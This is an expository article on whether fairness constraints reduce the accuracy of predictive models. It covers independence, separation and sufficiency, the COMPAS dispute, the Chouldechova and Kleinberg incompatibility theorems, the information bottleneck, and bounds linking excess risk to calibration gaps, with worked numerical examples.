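# Do fairness constraints necessarily make a predictive model less accurate?

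## What do accuracy and fairness mean for a prediction?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether computer predictions about people treat different groups fairly. Banks use such predictions to decide who gets a loan, employers to sift applications, and courts in many American states to help set bail or sentences. Researchers in computer science, statistics, law and philosophy have proposed dozens of numerical criteria for a fair prediction, and engineers can impose many of them on a model as constraints during training. Many people believe that any such constraint makes a model less accurate, because a model that must meet a second requirement can't predict as well as it otherwise might. Whether they are right depends on what "accurate" and "fair" mean, and both words have several meanings.

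### From features to a decision

Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan. For each applicant it has features X, such as income and credit history. The outcome Y is 1 if the applicant repays and 0 if not. The group attribute A, such as race or sex, defines the groups across which people want to judge fairness, and it may or may not be among the features. A model uses the features to compute a score R between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that Y is 1. The bank's decision is to accept applicants whose score is above a threshold and reject the rest. In other applications, Y = 1 means something unwelcome, such as a new arrest, so a "positive" decision can be bad for the person who receives it.

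An invented population of two groups, each with 100 people, illustrates these terms. Each person falls into one of three types based on their features.

| True probability of the outcome | People in group a | People in group b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 60 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 10 |

We expect 0.2 × 20 + 0.6 × 40 + 0.9 × 40 = 64 of the 100 people in group a to have the outcome, and the same calculation gives 39 of 100 in group b. These shares, 64% and 39%, are the groups' base rates.

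### Accuracy and loss

Accuracy is the share of decisions that turn out correct. Suppose the score equals the true probability and the threshold is 0.5, so everyone at 0.6 or 0.9 gets a yes and everyone at 0.2 gets a no. On average, the decision will be correct for 42 of the 70 people at 0.6, 45 of the 50 at 0.9, and 64 of the 80 at 0.2. That is 151 correct decisions out of 200, an accuracy of 75.5%. No other rule using the same features can do better on average, because this one picks the more likely outcome for every person.

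Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) state in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness, that a threshold of 1/2 on the true probability maximises accuracy, but this is only because accuracy counts both kinds of error equally. If a bad loan costs six times what a good loan earns, as in their illustration, lending is profitable only when the probability of repayment exceeds 6/7, or about 86%. A useless prediction can also have high accuracy. For example, a model that never predicts a fatal traffic accident will be right about nearly everyone.

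Accuracy depends only on which side of the threshold a score falls. To judge the score itself, statisticians use a loss, a penalty for each person that grows as the score moves away from what happened. Squared loss is (R − Y)². Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the score assigned to the actual outcome, so it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Consider someone whose true probability is 0.9. Scores of 0.9 and 0.55 both lead to a yes at a threshold of 0.5, so they give the same accuracy. But the expected squared loss is 0.09 with a score of 0.9 and 0.21 with a score of 0.55, and the expected log loss (in natural logarithms) rises from 0.33 to 0.62. Conversely, moving a score from 0.51 to 0.49 barely changes the loss but flips the decision. A theorem about loss therefore needs further argument before it can be applied to accuracy.

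A model's expected loss, or risk, is its average loss over the whole population. Nobody has data on the whole population, so empirical risk minimisation instead picks, from some class of models, the one with the smallest average loss on a set of past cases. Doing this without a fairness requirement is called unconstrained learning, which *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2018) describes as still the dominant practice.

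For a person with true probability p and score s, the expected squared loss is (s − p)² + p(1 − p). Setting s = p removes the first term, but the second doesn't depend on the score. Expected log loss is also lowest at s = p. The score that assigns everyone the true probability of the outcome, given everything observed, is called the Bayes-optimal score, and no predictor using the same information can have a lower expected loss. It still falls far short of predicting every outcome correctly. In the invented population, it assigns 0.6 to 70 people, about 28 of whom will not have the outcome.

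"Everything observed" is ambiguous, because a model may or may not have access to A. Liu and colleagues use the Bayes-optimal score computed from both the features and the group as their benchmark. A model's excess risk is its expected loss minus the benchmark's. It can be large because there is too little data, because the class of models is too simple, or because group membership helps predict the outcome and the features do not reveal it. In the invented population, the group adds no information beyond the features, since features that give a score of 0.6 in one group also give 0.6 in the other.

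### Mutual information

Fairness criteria are statements about which quantities depend on which, and mutual information measures such dependence. Write H(U) for the uncertainty about a quantity U, which is one bit for a fair coin and zero for something certain. The mutual information of U and V is the amount by which knowing V reduces that uncertainty on average:

I(U;V) = H(U) − H(U|V)

It is zero exactly when U and V are independent. Conditional mutual information is the reduction that V still brings to someone who already knows W:

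I(U;V|W) = H(U|W) − H(U|V,W)

The conditional mutual information I(U;V|W) is zero exactly when U and V are independent among people who share the same W. Benger and Ligett (2025), in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, use mutual information and conditional mutual information to measure how far a predictor departs from a fairness criterion. They also note that maximising I(R;Y), the information that the score carries about the outcome, is equivalent to minimising log loss. This equivalence assumes that users read each score value as the share of people with that score who actually have the outcome. Swapping the values 0.1 and 0.9 would lose no information, but log loss would be very high if the swapped values were taken as probabilities.

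### Three families of fairness criteria

Barocas and colleagues reduce the many proposals to three basic conditions.

| Criterion | Condition on the score | Meaning for a yes-or-no decision | In information terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | R does not depend on A | Equal selection rates | I(R;A) = 0 |
| Separation | R does not depend on A, given Y | Equal false positive and false negative rates | I(R;A\|Y) = 0 |
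| Sufficiency | Y does not depend on A, given R | A yes is right equally often in every group, and so is a no | I(Y;A\|R) = 0 |

Independence, which many authors call demographic parity, is the easiest criterion to state. A firm meets it by hiring 10% of the applicants from every group. But Barocas and colleagues point out that such a firm could still choose carefully in one group and carelessly in another, and that the carelessly chosen hires would then perform worse and leave their group with a bad track record. In their survey of the field, *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023) stress a different drawback, that even a perfect predictor violates independence when base rates differ between groups. In the invented population, a perfect predictor would select about 64% of group a and 39% of group b.

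Separation, or equalized odds, requires groups to have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome who get a yes, and the false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome who get a no. Selection rates can still differ between groups when their base rates, the shares of people with the outcome, differ. A perfect predictor satisfies separation because it makes neither error. Defenders of separation care about who is harmed by mistakes, especially where the group with higher error rates has a history of disadvantage. Critics reply that an optimal predictor will generally have unequal error rates when base rates differ, so equalising them can mean predicting worse for some group than one could.

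Sufficiency conditions on the score instead of the outcome. It requires that group membership not help predict the outcome once the score is known, so applicants who score 0.6 must repay at the same rate in every group. Calibration within groups is slightly stronger because it also requires that rate to be 60%. A score that satisfies sufficiency can be calibrated by relabeling its values. For example, if people who score 0.3 repay 60% of the time in both groups, their score should be relabeled 0.6. In the 1960s, T. Anne Cleary used a linear version of sufficiency to study whether the Scholastic Aptitude Test was biased between Black and White students. A calibrated score isn't necessarily useful, however. Liu and colleagues mention one that assigns everyone their group's base rate, which is perfectly calibrated within groups but ignores everything else about the person.

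### Two meanings of "predictive parity"

The term "predictive parity" has caused confusion because sources define it differently. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, applies it to decisions at a particular threshold and requires the share of positive decisions that are right, called precision or positive predictive value, to be equal in every group. Tang and colleagues use the term for sufficiency, the condition that Y does not depend on A given the prediction, and list "calibration" as a synonym. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* likewise uses "predictive parity" for scores that mean the same thing in every group, and treats equal precision as a separate measure with a similar motivation.

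Calibration within groups and predictive parity are nearly the same for a prediction with only two values, but they differ for a score with many values, because a yes groups together everyone above the threshold. If the people accepted from one group mostly score 0.9 and those accepted from the other mostly score 0.6, a yes will be right more often in the first group, even though a given score corresponds to the same probability in both. Chouldechova warns that a well-calibrated score can fail predictive parity. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a 2026 course text for Stanford's MSE 125, wrongly states that a score calibrated within groups satisfies predictive parity at every threshold.

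Much of the dispute about how much accuracy is lost to fairness depends on the difference between scores and decisions. The theorems about what ordinary training achieves concern scores, while people receive decisions. It is safest to use "predictive parity" only for equal precision of positive decisions and "sufficiency" for the condition on scores.

### The COMPAS dispute

These definitions drew public attention in May 2016, when the investigative newsroom ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS, a tool that the company Northpointe sold to courts. COMPAS rates defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10 and does not use race as an input. ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the following two years.

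Stanford MSE 125 recomputes the main figures, counting a score of 5 or more as high risk. Among defendants with no recorded reoffence, 42.3% of Black defendants and 22.0% of White defendants had a high-risk label. Among those with a recorded reoffence, 28.5% of Black defendants and 49.6% of White defendants had a low-risk label. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. In the terms above, its complaint was that the tool violated separation.

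Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the conclusion and appealed to predictive parity. By the same recomputation, the high-risk label was right for similar shares of the defendants who received it, 65.0% of Black defendants and 59.5% of White defendants. Chouldechova's plots show that the score is approximately calibrated and that its precision is roughly equal for the two groups at ProPublica's cut-off and above. Some critics thought that cut-off was too low, but she found that large gaps in the error rates remained at a higher one. ProPublica answered that the test might serve its customers, mainly judges, but that things "look very different when analyzed from the perspective of the defendants".

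According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a processing error in the data raised the overall two-year recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Precision depends on the base rate, so the error distorts the levels of precision in this dataset. It hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates, which are therefore more reliable.

### The incompatibility theorems

Chouldechova showed that the two complaints about COMPAS had a common source. Let p be a group's base rate, and write FPR and FNR for its false positive and false negative rates. As shares of the whole group, correct positive decisions make up p × (1 − FNR) and mistaken ones (1 − p) × FPR. Precision fixes the ratio of mistaken to correct ones, and rearranging gives

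FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool has a precision of 65% in two groups and catches 70% of the people with the outcome in each. In the recomputed data, the base rate is 52.3% for Black defendants and 39.1% for White defendants. With these base rates, the equation gives false positive rates of 41% and 24%, respectively. So when base rates differ, a tool with predictive parity cannot also have equal error rates unless it makes no false positives or no correct positive decisions.

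In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a companion result for scores. They showed that calibration within groups is generally incompatible with two balance conditions: people with the outcome must have the same average score in both groups, and so must people without it. Balance is weaker than separation because only the averages have to match, so proving that it conflicts with calibration is a stronger result.

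A short calculation shows why the conditions clash. Let m₁ be the average score of people with the outcome and m₀ that of people without it. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, hence

p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀ = p

Balance makes m₁ and m₀ the same in both groups. Two different values of p can then satisfy the equation only if m₀ = 0 and m₁ = 1, which is perfect prediction.

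The theorem has two exceptions, perfect prediction and equal base rates. When base rates are equal, a score can meet all three conditions, but not every score does. One that always does is the uninformative score that assigns everyone the common base rate. Requiring only approximate fairness helps only a little, because Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

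Independence also conflicts with the other criteria. Barocas and colleagues prove that a score cannot satisfy both independence and sufficiency when base rates differ. If base rates differ, the outcome is binary, and the score carries some information about the outcome, it cannot satisfy both independence and separation either.

Summaries of these results often omit their limits. Benger and Ligett construct an exception with more than two possible outcomes. In their example, the outcome is the exact sequence of three flips of a coin whose bias depends on the group, and the prediction is the number of heads. This prediction satisfies both separation and sufficiency, even though the groups differ in how often each outcome occurs and the number of heads does not determine the sequence. The conflict also requires both criteria to apply to the same object. A decision-maker can start from a score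 that satisfies sufficiency and still make decisions with equal error rates across groups by setting a different threshold for each group and sometimes randomizing.

These theorems describe conflicts between fairness criteria and do not involve accuracy or loss. To link them to accuracy, Tang and colleagues add the premise that unconstrained optimisation can yield sufficiency as a by-product, and infer that every criterion incompatible with sufficiency must reduce accuracy. Whether a particular model must lose accuracy to become fairer also depends on where it starts. The Pareto frontier is the set of models on which neither fairness nor accuracy can improve without worsening the other, and a model short of the frontier can improve on both. In the invented population, the Bayes-optimal score with a threshold of 0.5 already reaches the highest possible accuracy, 75.5%, but its precision and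 error rates differ between the groups.

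## Why would ordinary training make a score mean the same for every group?

Tang and colleagues explain in one short paragraph why they expect unconstrained learning to produce sufficiency. They give no proof, and say only that a principle from information theory, the information bottleneck, "aligns with" the criterion. Spelled out, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. A good prediction is a bottleneck between the features, including the group attribute, and the outcome. It should capture as much as possible of what the features reveal about the outcome.
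2. If the prediction captures all of it, group membership has nothing left to add, because it was one of the features.
3. When group membership adds nothing to the prediction, the prediction satisfies sufficiency.
4. A model trained only to predict well can therefore satisfy sufficiency as a by-product, with no trade-off between the two aims.

They write that unconstrained optimisation "can" produce predictive parity, their name for sufficiency, as a by-product, but they don't say that it always does. To see when it does, we need to know what a bottleneck is and how it relates to ordinary training.

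### The information bottleneck

*The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) describes a way to summarise a signal while keeping the part that matters. A speech recording holds far more information than its transcript, so one can compress it enormously without losing the words. The older theory of lossy compression requires someone to specify beforehand how bad each distortion is, and nobody knows the right measure for speech. Tishby and his colleagues instead chose a second variable, such as the transcript, and counted as relevant whatever helps predict it.

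In the lending example, X is the applicant's file, Y is repayment, and R is a short code computed from the file. The method chooses the code that minimises

I(X;R) − β I(R;Y)

The term I(X;R) is the number of bits the code retains about the file. It is zero if everyone gets the same code and largest if the code reproduces the whole file. The term I(R;Y) is the information the code carries about repayment, and it is subtracted because more of it is better. The number β sets how heavily information about repayment counts relative to information about the file. With β = 10, one more bit about repayment justifies retaining up to ten more bits about the file. At β = 0 the best code is the same for everyone, and as β grows the code becomes more detailed.

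Because R is computed from X, it can't carry more information about the outcome Y than X does. This is the data processing inequality, I(R;Y) ≤ I(X;Y).

### Sufficient statistics and sufficiency

A code that reaches the limit, with I(R;Y) = I(X;Y), is a sufficient statistic, meaning that it keeps everything the features reveal about the outcome. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* (2021) notes that the complete file is trivially a sufficient statistic but is too bulky to be practical. A minimal sufficient statistic can be computed from any other sufficient statistic, so it retains the least information about X.

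A yes-or-no outcome always has an exact minimal sufficient statistic, although Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, warn that one may not exist for every distribution. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, describe the most compressed code that loses no information about the outcome, which groups two inputs together exactly when they give the same outcome probabilities. For a yes-or-no outcome, this code groups together all people with the same true probability, so the score that assigns everyone their true probability, given the features, is a minimal sufficient statistic. In the invented population of 200 people, this score has three values, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, however long the files are.

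A sufficient statistic makes the outcome independent of all the features, given R, while the fairness criterion of sufficiency only requires the outcome to be independent of the group attribute, given R. If the group attribute is one of the features, a sufficient statistic also satisfies the fairness criterion, because when the features together add no information about the outcome beyond R, no single feature does either. The converse is false. The score that assigns everyone their group's base rate satisfies the fairness criterion, but other features can still help predict the outcome.

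### Why minimising log loss maximises information

Ordinary training minimises a loss and never computes a mutual information, so the argument needs a link between the two. Take all the people with score r, and suppose that a share q of them has the outcome. If we forecast a probability s for each of them, the expected log loss is

−q log s − (1 − q) log(1 − s)

This is lowest at s = q, where it equals the uncertainty about the outcome among these people. The lowest log loss available to someone who sees only R, averaged over all scores, is therefore H(Y|R) = H(Y) − I(R;Y). *On Experiments* (2025) shows more generally that seeing any signal lowers the best achievable log loss by the signal's mutual information with the outcome. Since H(Y) depends only on the population, the score with the most information about the outcome also allows the lowest log loss.

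A score can still have the wrong numbers attached to it, which adds a penalty:

expected log loss = H(Y) − I(R;Y) + penalty for miscalibration

The penalty is zero if the score r equals the share of people with that score who have the outcome. Training can therefore lower the loss by giving different scores to people with different probabilities of the outcome, and by moving each score to the share of people with it who have the outcome.

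In the invented population, 103 of the 200 people are expected to have the outcome, which makes H(Y) 0.999 bits. Knowing the true-probability score reduces this to 0.746 bits, so the score gives 0.253 bits of information about the outcome.

### A violation of sufficiency is lost information

The chain rule of mutual information says that what the score and the group reveal together is what the score reveals plus what the group adds to it:

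I(R,A;Y) = I(R;Y) + I(A;Y|R)

Rearranging gives the central identity:

I(A;Y|R) = I(R,A;Y) − I(R;Y)

The left side measures the violation of sufficiency, and it equals the right side, the predictive information we lose by looking at the score and ignoring the group. *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (Jiao, Courtade and colleagues, 2014) studies how much a forecaster gains from an extra piece of information. Under log loss, a forecaster who already has R gains I(A;Y|R) from learning A. A violation of 0.01 bits thus means that a forecaster who also learned the group could lower the log loss by 0.01 bits per person.

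The true-probability score passes this test in the invented population. Among people who score 0.6, we expect 24 of 40 in group a and 18 of 30 in group b to have the outcome, which is 60% in both. The shares also match at scores of 0.2 and 0.9. Group membership alone carries 0.046 bits about the outcome, but the score already contains all of that information. Hence I(R,A;Y) = I(R;Y) = 0.253 bits, and the violation is zero.

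Now suppose that a model fails to distinguish the people at 0.6 from those at 0.9 and gives all 120 of them their average, 0.725. Of the people with this score, 60 of 80 in group a have the outcome (75%), compared with 27 of 40 in group b (67.5%), so the same score means different things in the two groups. Replacing it with 0.75 in group a and 0.675 in group b lowers the log loss by 0.0027 bits per person, which is exactly the size of the violation. Ordinary training tends towards sufficiency because, while a violation remains, a model that can correct its scores for group membership can lower its loss by doing so.

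*A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition* (Hamman and Dutta, 2024), which also uses "predictive parity" for sufficiency, gives an extreme example. Qualified candidates are equally common in two groups. A model approves the qualified candidates in one group and the unqualified candidates in the other. Approval alone gives no information about whether a candidate is qualified, but approval and group together determine it. The violation of sufficiency is one bit, which is all the information there is about qualification.

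### A ceiling on the violation

The score is computed from the features, so the score and the group together can't reveal more than the features and the group. This turns the identity into a bound:

I(A;Y|R) ≤ I(X,A;Y) − I(R;Y)

The right side is everything the score loses compared with full knowledge of the features and the group. It equals the excess risk in log loss if the score is calibrated, and is smaller than the excess risk if the score is miscalibrated. Either way, a small excess risk allows only a small violation, and zero excess risk allows none. Liu and colleagues prove a related bound on the gaps in probability for both log loss and squared loss.

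The violation of sufficiency is usually smaller than the ceiling. The score that merges 0.6 and 0.9 loses 0.052 bits, but only 0.003 of those come from violating sufficiency. The other 0.049 are lost because the score doesn't tell the two types apart within each group, and knowing someone's group doesn't help with that.

| Score in the invented population | Information about the outcome (bits) | Information lost (bits) | Violation of sufficiency (bits) |
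|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.253 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 and 0.9 merged into 0.725 | 0.201 | 0.052 | 0.003 |
| Group's base rate | 0.046 | 0.208 | 0 |
| Same score for everyone | 0 | 0.253 | 0.046 |

The table also shows that better prediction does not always bring a score closer to sufficiency. Moving from the base-rate score to the merged score more than quadruples the information about the outcome, yet it introduces a violation where there was none. Hertweck and Räz (2022), in *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria*, explain why with another form of the identity:

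I(A;Y|R) = I(A;Y) + I(R;Y|A) − I(R;Y)

The first term depends only on the population. A better score raises I(R;Y), which pushes the violation down, but it can also raise I(R;Y|A), the information the score carries within groups, which pushes the violation up. The violation grows if the second effect is larger. The bound still rules out a large violation in a score close to the best possible one.

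The argument does not depend on a peculiarity of log loss. Jiao and colleagues prove that, under a natural consistency requirement, mutual information is the only measure of predictive benefit when the outcome has three or more possible values. When the outcome has only two, other measures also qualify, including one derived from squared loss. Knowing a person's group as well as their score lowers the best achievable squared loss by the average squared gap between two outcome rates: the rate among people in that group with that score, and the rate among everyone with that score. The gap is zero for everyone exactly when the score satisfies sufficiency, so minimising squared loss favours the same correction.

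### When does the argument hold?

The argument requires a score that loses nothing about the outcome. For a score computed from the features alone, the loss has two parts:

I(X,A;Y) − I(R;Y) = [I(X;Y) − I(R;Y)] + I(A;Y|X)

The term in brackets is the information about the outcome that is in the features but not in the score. With enough data and a flexible enough class of models, training can make this term as small as we like. It usually can't be made that small for a yes-or-no decision, which gives many different probabilities the same label. The last term, I(A;Y|X), is the information the group adds about the outcome beyond the features, so no amount of training on the features can recover it.

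That last part is zero if the features encode the group, as in the version by Tang and colleagues, who include the protected attribute among the features. It is also zero if the outcome is independent of the group given the features, as in the invented population, even when the features don't reveal group membership. If neither condition holds, a score can reflect all the information the features carry about the outcome and still violate sufficiency. Benger and Ligett prove that in some populations no score computed from the features can satisfy it.

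However, a score can satisfy sufficiency without being as accurate as possible. Liu and colleagues show that the Bayes-optimal score computed from both the features and the group is always calibrated within groups. They then prove that this remains true after discarding any of the features, as long as the score still uses the group and is the true probability given what is left. This is because the score equals the share of people with the outcome among those in the same group with the same remaining features. If several kinds of people in a group get a score of 0.7, then 70% of each kind have the outcome, so 70% of them all together do too.

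For example, the corrected scores of 0.75 and 0.675 in the invented population are calibrated within both groups, even though they merge the people at 0.6 with those at 0.9 and so lose 0.049 bits of information. A crude model can therefore satisfy sufficiency if it uses group membership correctly, while a more informative model that ignores group membership may fail to.

### Does compression help?

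Despite the name "bottleneck", removing the influence of the group doesn't require compressing the features, because the identity doesn't contain the compression term I(X;R). Even a "score" that passes on all the features unchanged satisfies sufficiency if the outcome is independent of the group given the features. Benger and Ligett use this score in their proof that a predictor satisfying sufficiency exists.

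Compression can even destroy sufficiency. Tishby and colleagues derive a formula for the best code at a given β:

p(r|x) ∝ p(r) exp(−β D)

Here p(r|x) is the probability that a person with features x gets code r. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far that person's outcome probabilities are from those of the people with code r. People are more likely to get codes for which D is small. But if β is finite and no probability is exactly 0 or 1, the exponential is never zero, so everyone has some chance of getting every code in use. People with different outcome probabilities will therefore sometimes share a code. If the mix of people with a given code differs between groups, the code means something different for each group.

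A second invented population shows how large the effect can be. It has two types of people, with true probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Group a has 80 people of the first type and 20 of the second, and group b has the reverse. The features reveal only a person's type, so the true-probability score would satisfy sufficiency. Solving the bottleneck problem gives the following results.

| β | Best code | Group a: share with the outcome, given the higher code | Group b: share with the outcome, given the higher code |
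|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25 | Everyone gets the same code | 56% | 44% |
| 30 | About one person in six gets the other type's code | 59% | 51% |
| 50 | About one person in fifty gets the other type's code | 59.9% | 58.5% |
| Approaching infinity | Each type has its own code | 60% | 60% |

The first row has only one code, so its shares are the base rates. Telling the two types apart takes one bit about the file but yields only 0.029 bits about the outcome, so it is worthwhile only if β is large. Even at β = 20, where a bit about the outcome counts as much as twenty bits about the file, the best code contains no information about the file.

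Wu, Fischer and colleagues study this threshold in general in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* (2019), and one of their formulas gives the value of 25 for the population above. They also observed the threshold in an experiment, where they trained bottleneck models to tell handwritten zeros from ones after randomly flipping 20% of the labels. Below β = 3.25 the models did no better than guessing, and just above it their accuracy rose sharply. With noisier labels the threshold could reach about 500. If the features determine the outcome completely, any β above 1 is enough for the code to carry some information. Outcomes such as loan repayment or a new arrest are hard to predict, so they resemble the noisy case, where compression does the most damage.

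Shalizi and Crutchfield describe the general tradeoff, in which the bottleneck gives up 1/β bits of predictive information for each bit it removes from the description. It groups people by their true probability, without losing predictive information, only in the limit as β goes to infinity.

Compression does not provide other kinds of fairness either. In *Fairness in Supervised Learning*, Ghassami, Khodadadian and Kiyavash (2018) designed a bottleneck to produce predictions that satisfy separation. Limiting I(X;R) would not have been enough, so they also had to limit I(A;R|Y), which measures violations of separation. They also assumed that the outcome is independent of the group given the features.

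Compression can still bring a score closer to sufficiency indirectly, by preventing overfitting and so improving prediction. Tishby and Zaslavsky argue that a model needs compression to generalise from a limited number of cases. In the bound they use, the error in estimating I(R;Y) grows in proportion to the number of different codes and shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. A model with too many codes may fit chance patterns in its training data, and its scores can then be wrong for new people, perhaps by different amounts in different groups.

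Ordinary training has no explicit compression term. According to *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning* (2020), the bottleneck objective reduces to maximum likelihood as β goes to infinity. For a score meant as a probability, maximum likelihood is the same as minimising log loss. The bottleneck therefore matches Tang and colleagues' account of unconstrained learning only in the limit where compression has no weight. Their conclusion is correct in that limit, provided that the features encode the group or make it irrelevant to the outcome, and it follows from the identity without the bottleneck.

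## How well calibrated for each group are trained models?

Real models never quite reach the Bayes-optimal score, so we should expect some violation of sufficiency. The ceiling in bits applies to these models too, but it is hard to tell what a violation of 0.003 bits means for a loan applicant. Liu and colleagues measure violations in units of probability instead. They prove an upper bound on the violation for a given excess risk and test it on two datasets. Later researchers have studied the same question for dozens of overlapping groups at once.

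### Two gaps

Take one person and compare two outcome rates: the rate among everyone with the same score, and the rate among people with that score who also belong to the same group. The sufficiency gap is the average absolute difference between the two:

sufficiency gap = E| P(Y=1|R) − P(Y=1|R,A) |

The calibration gap compares the rate within the group with the score itself:

calibration gap = E| R − P(Y=1|R,A) |

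A score of 0.3 that corresponds to a 60% repayment rate in every group has a calibration gap of 0.3 but no sufficiency gap.

In the invented population, the score that merges 0.6 and 0.9 into 0.725 is off by 0.025 for 80 people in group a, off by 0.05 for 40 people in group b, and exactly right for the other 80 people. Averaged over all 200, both gaps are 0.02.

### The excess-risk theorem

Liu and colleagues' main theorem applies to any score computed from the features, however someone arrived at it:

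sufficiency gap, calibration gap ≤ 4 √(excess risk / κ)

If a person's true probability is p and the score is s, the expected loss exceeds the lowest possible by at least κ(s − p)², where the constant κ depends on the loss. It is 1 for squared loss and about 2.9 for log loss measured in bits.

The proof goes through the squared distance between the score and the Bayes-optimal score. A short version runs as follows:

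1. Under squared loss, the excess risk is exactly the average of (R − p)², where p is the true probability given the features and the group. Under log loss, it is at least κ times that average.
2. Among people in one group with one score, the outcome rate is the average of their true probabilities. The score therefore differs from that rate by the average of R − p. Positive and negative errors can cancel in an average, so the square of this difference is never larger than the average of (R − p)² among the same people.
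3. An average absolute difference is never larger than the square root of the average squared difference. The calibration gap is therefore at most √(excess risk / κ).
4. Among all the numbers we could attach to a score, the overall outcome rate for that score is closest to the groups' separate rates in average squared distance. It is at least as close as the score itself, so the sufficiency gap obeys the same bound.

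This argument gives a constant of 1. Liu and colleagues get 4 for the sufficiency gap because they compare both rates with the Bayes-optimal score separately, and each step loosens the bound by some factor. In the invented population, the merged score has an excess squared loss of 0.013, so the theorem limits the gaps to 0.46 and the shorter argument to 0.11. The actual gaps are 0.02 because most of the merged score's errors cancel. The score is too high for the people at 0.6 and too low for those at 0.9, and each group includes both kinds of people.

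For a single group a, the bound becomes

gap in group a ≤ 2 √(excess risk / (κ × share of people in group a))

The printed proof gives a factor of 4 for the sufficiency gap, not the stated 2, but the shorter argument again gives a factor of 1, so the stated bound is correct.

Dividing by the group's share makes the bound much weaker for small groups. Suppose a model is off by 0.2 for every member of a group that makes up 1% of the population and is perfect for everyone else. Its excess squared loss is only 0.01 × 0.2² = 0.0004, which few developers would notice. A low average loss is therefore weak evidence that a model is well calibrated for a small minority.

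### Where excess risk comes from

For squared loss, Liu and colleagues split the excess risk into three parts:

excess risk = estimation error + approximation error + missing group information

Estimation error is the difference in loss between the trained model and the best model in its class. It comes from having too few cases, so it usually shrinks as more arrive. Approximation error is the difference in loss between the best model in the class and the best possible score computed from the features. A straight-line model of a curved relationship has this error however much data it gets, and the remedy is a richer class of models.

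The loss from missing group information is the average variance of the true probability across groups among people with identical features. For example, if such people are split equally between two groups with true probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, the best score that doesn't use group membership is 0.6 for everyone, which adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the squared loss. This loss is the squared-loss counterpart of I(A;Y|X), so training on the features can't reduce it.

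Liu and colleagues also bound the sufficiency gap for the best score computed from the features alone. The gap is at most √(2 ln 2 × I(A;Y|X)), where I(A;Y|X) is the information, in bits, that the group adds about the outcome beyond the features. If the group adds 0.01 bits, the gap is at most 0.12. A model can therefore come close to sufficiency without using the group attribute if the attribute would have added little information.

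### Why small losses can leave larger gaps

The square root weakens the theorem considerably. Cutting the excess risk to a quarter only halves the bound on the gap, and an excess squared loss of 0.0001 still allows a gap of 0.01. Liu and colleagues construct an example showing that the square root is unavoidable.

In their example, each person is a point on a circle of radius 1. The true probability of the outcome rises steadily in one direction, from 1/4 at one edge of the circle to 3/4 at the opposite edge. A line through the centre divides the people into two groups. The model has the right form but must estimate the direction from n cases, and its estimate will be off by some angle φ.

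Suppose that the line between the groups runs along the estimated direction and that the model is wrong only about the angle. At any given score, the true probability is then higher than the score on one side of the line and lower on the other. The sufficiency gap is sin φ/(2π), and the excess squared loss is (1 − cos φ)/16. When φ is 10 degrees, the gap is 0.028 and the excess loss is 0.0009, whose square root is 0.031. The gap is therefore about 90% of the upper bound from the shorter argument. For other dividing lines, the gap is smaller by a factor that depends on the line's angle but not on n.

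With n cases, the error in the angle and the gap are both typically of order 1/√n, although the excess risk is of order 1/n. The same holds for any method that learns a linear score from these cases, including methods designed to enforce calibration, so in the worst case none of them improves on ordinary training by more than a constant factor. In a second construction, the gap for a small group that makes up a share p of the population is of order 1/√(pn), so a group a quarter the size of another has about twice the gap.

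### Logistic regression on two datasets

Excess risk can't be observed in real data because nobody knows the true probabilities. In experiments from 2018, Liu and colleagues therefore varied things that should affect it, such as the number of training cases, and measured how the gaps changed. They used logistic regression, a simple model by current standards, which computes a weighted sum of the features and converts it into a probability.

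The Adult dataset contains 14 demographic features of 48,842 people, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The Broward dataset, which other researchers derived from ProPublica's COMPAS data, contains seven features of 7,214 people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014. The task is to predict whether a person reoffends within two years. Liu and colleagues trained on 80% of each dataset and tested on the rest.

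For Adult, they divided the scores into ten equal intervals and plotted each group's outcome rate in each interval. When the model used all the features, including gender and race, the score was calibrated for both attributes. Without the group attribute, it was only slightly less calibrated, and the groups' 95% confidence intervals still overlapped in every score interval. The same score was also nearly calibrated for groups defined by age, education, type of employer and working hours, and for combinations of race and gender. For each of these groupings, the confidence intervals overlapped in all or most score intervals. But overlap is weak evidence of calibration for a small group, because its wide confidence intervals would overlap with others even if its true rate were quite different.

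The effects of data and features agree with the theorem. With more training cases, log loss and the sufficiency gap both fell, and the gap for race approached zero. Both rose with fewer features and with a stronger penalty on large weights, which makes the model simpler. More data did not shrink the separation gap, which is the average difference between a group's mean score and everyone's mean score among people with the same outcome. Liu and colleagues prove that this gap can't vanish for a nearly optimal score when base rates differ and outcomes are hard to predict.

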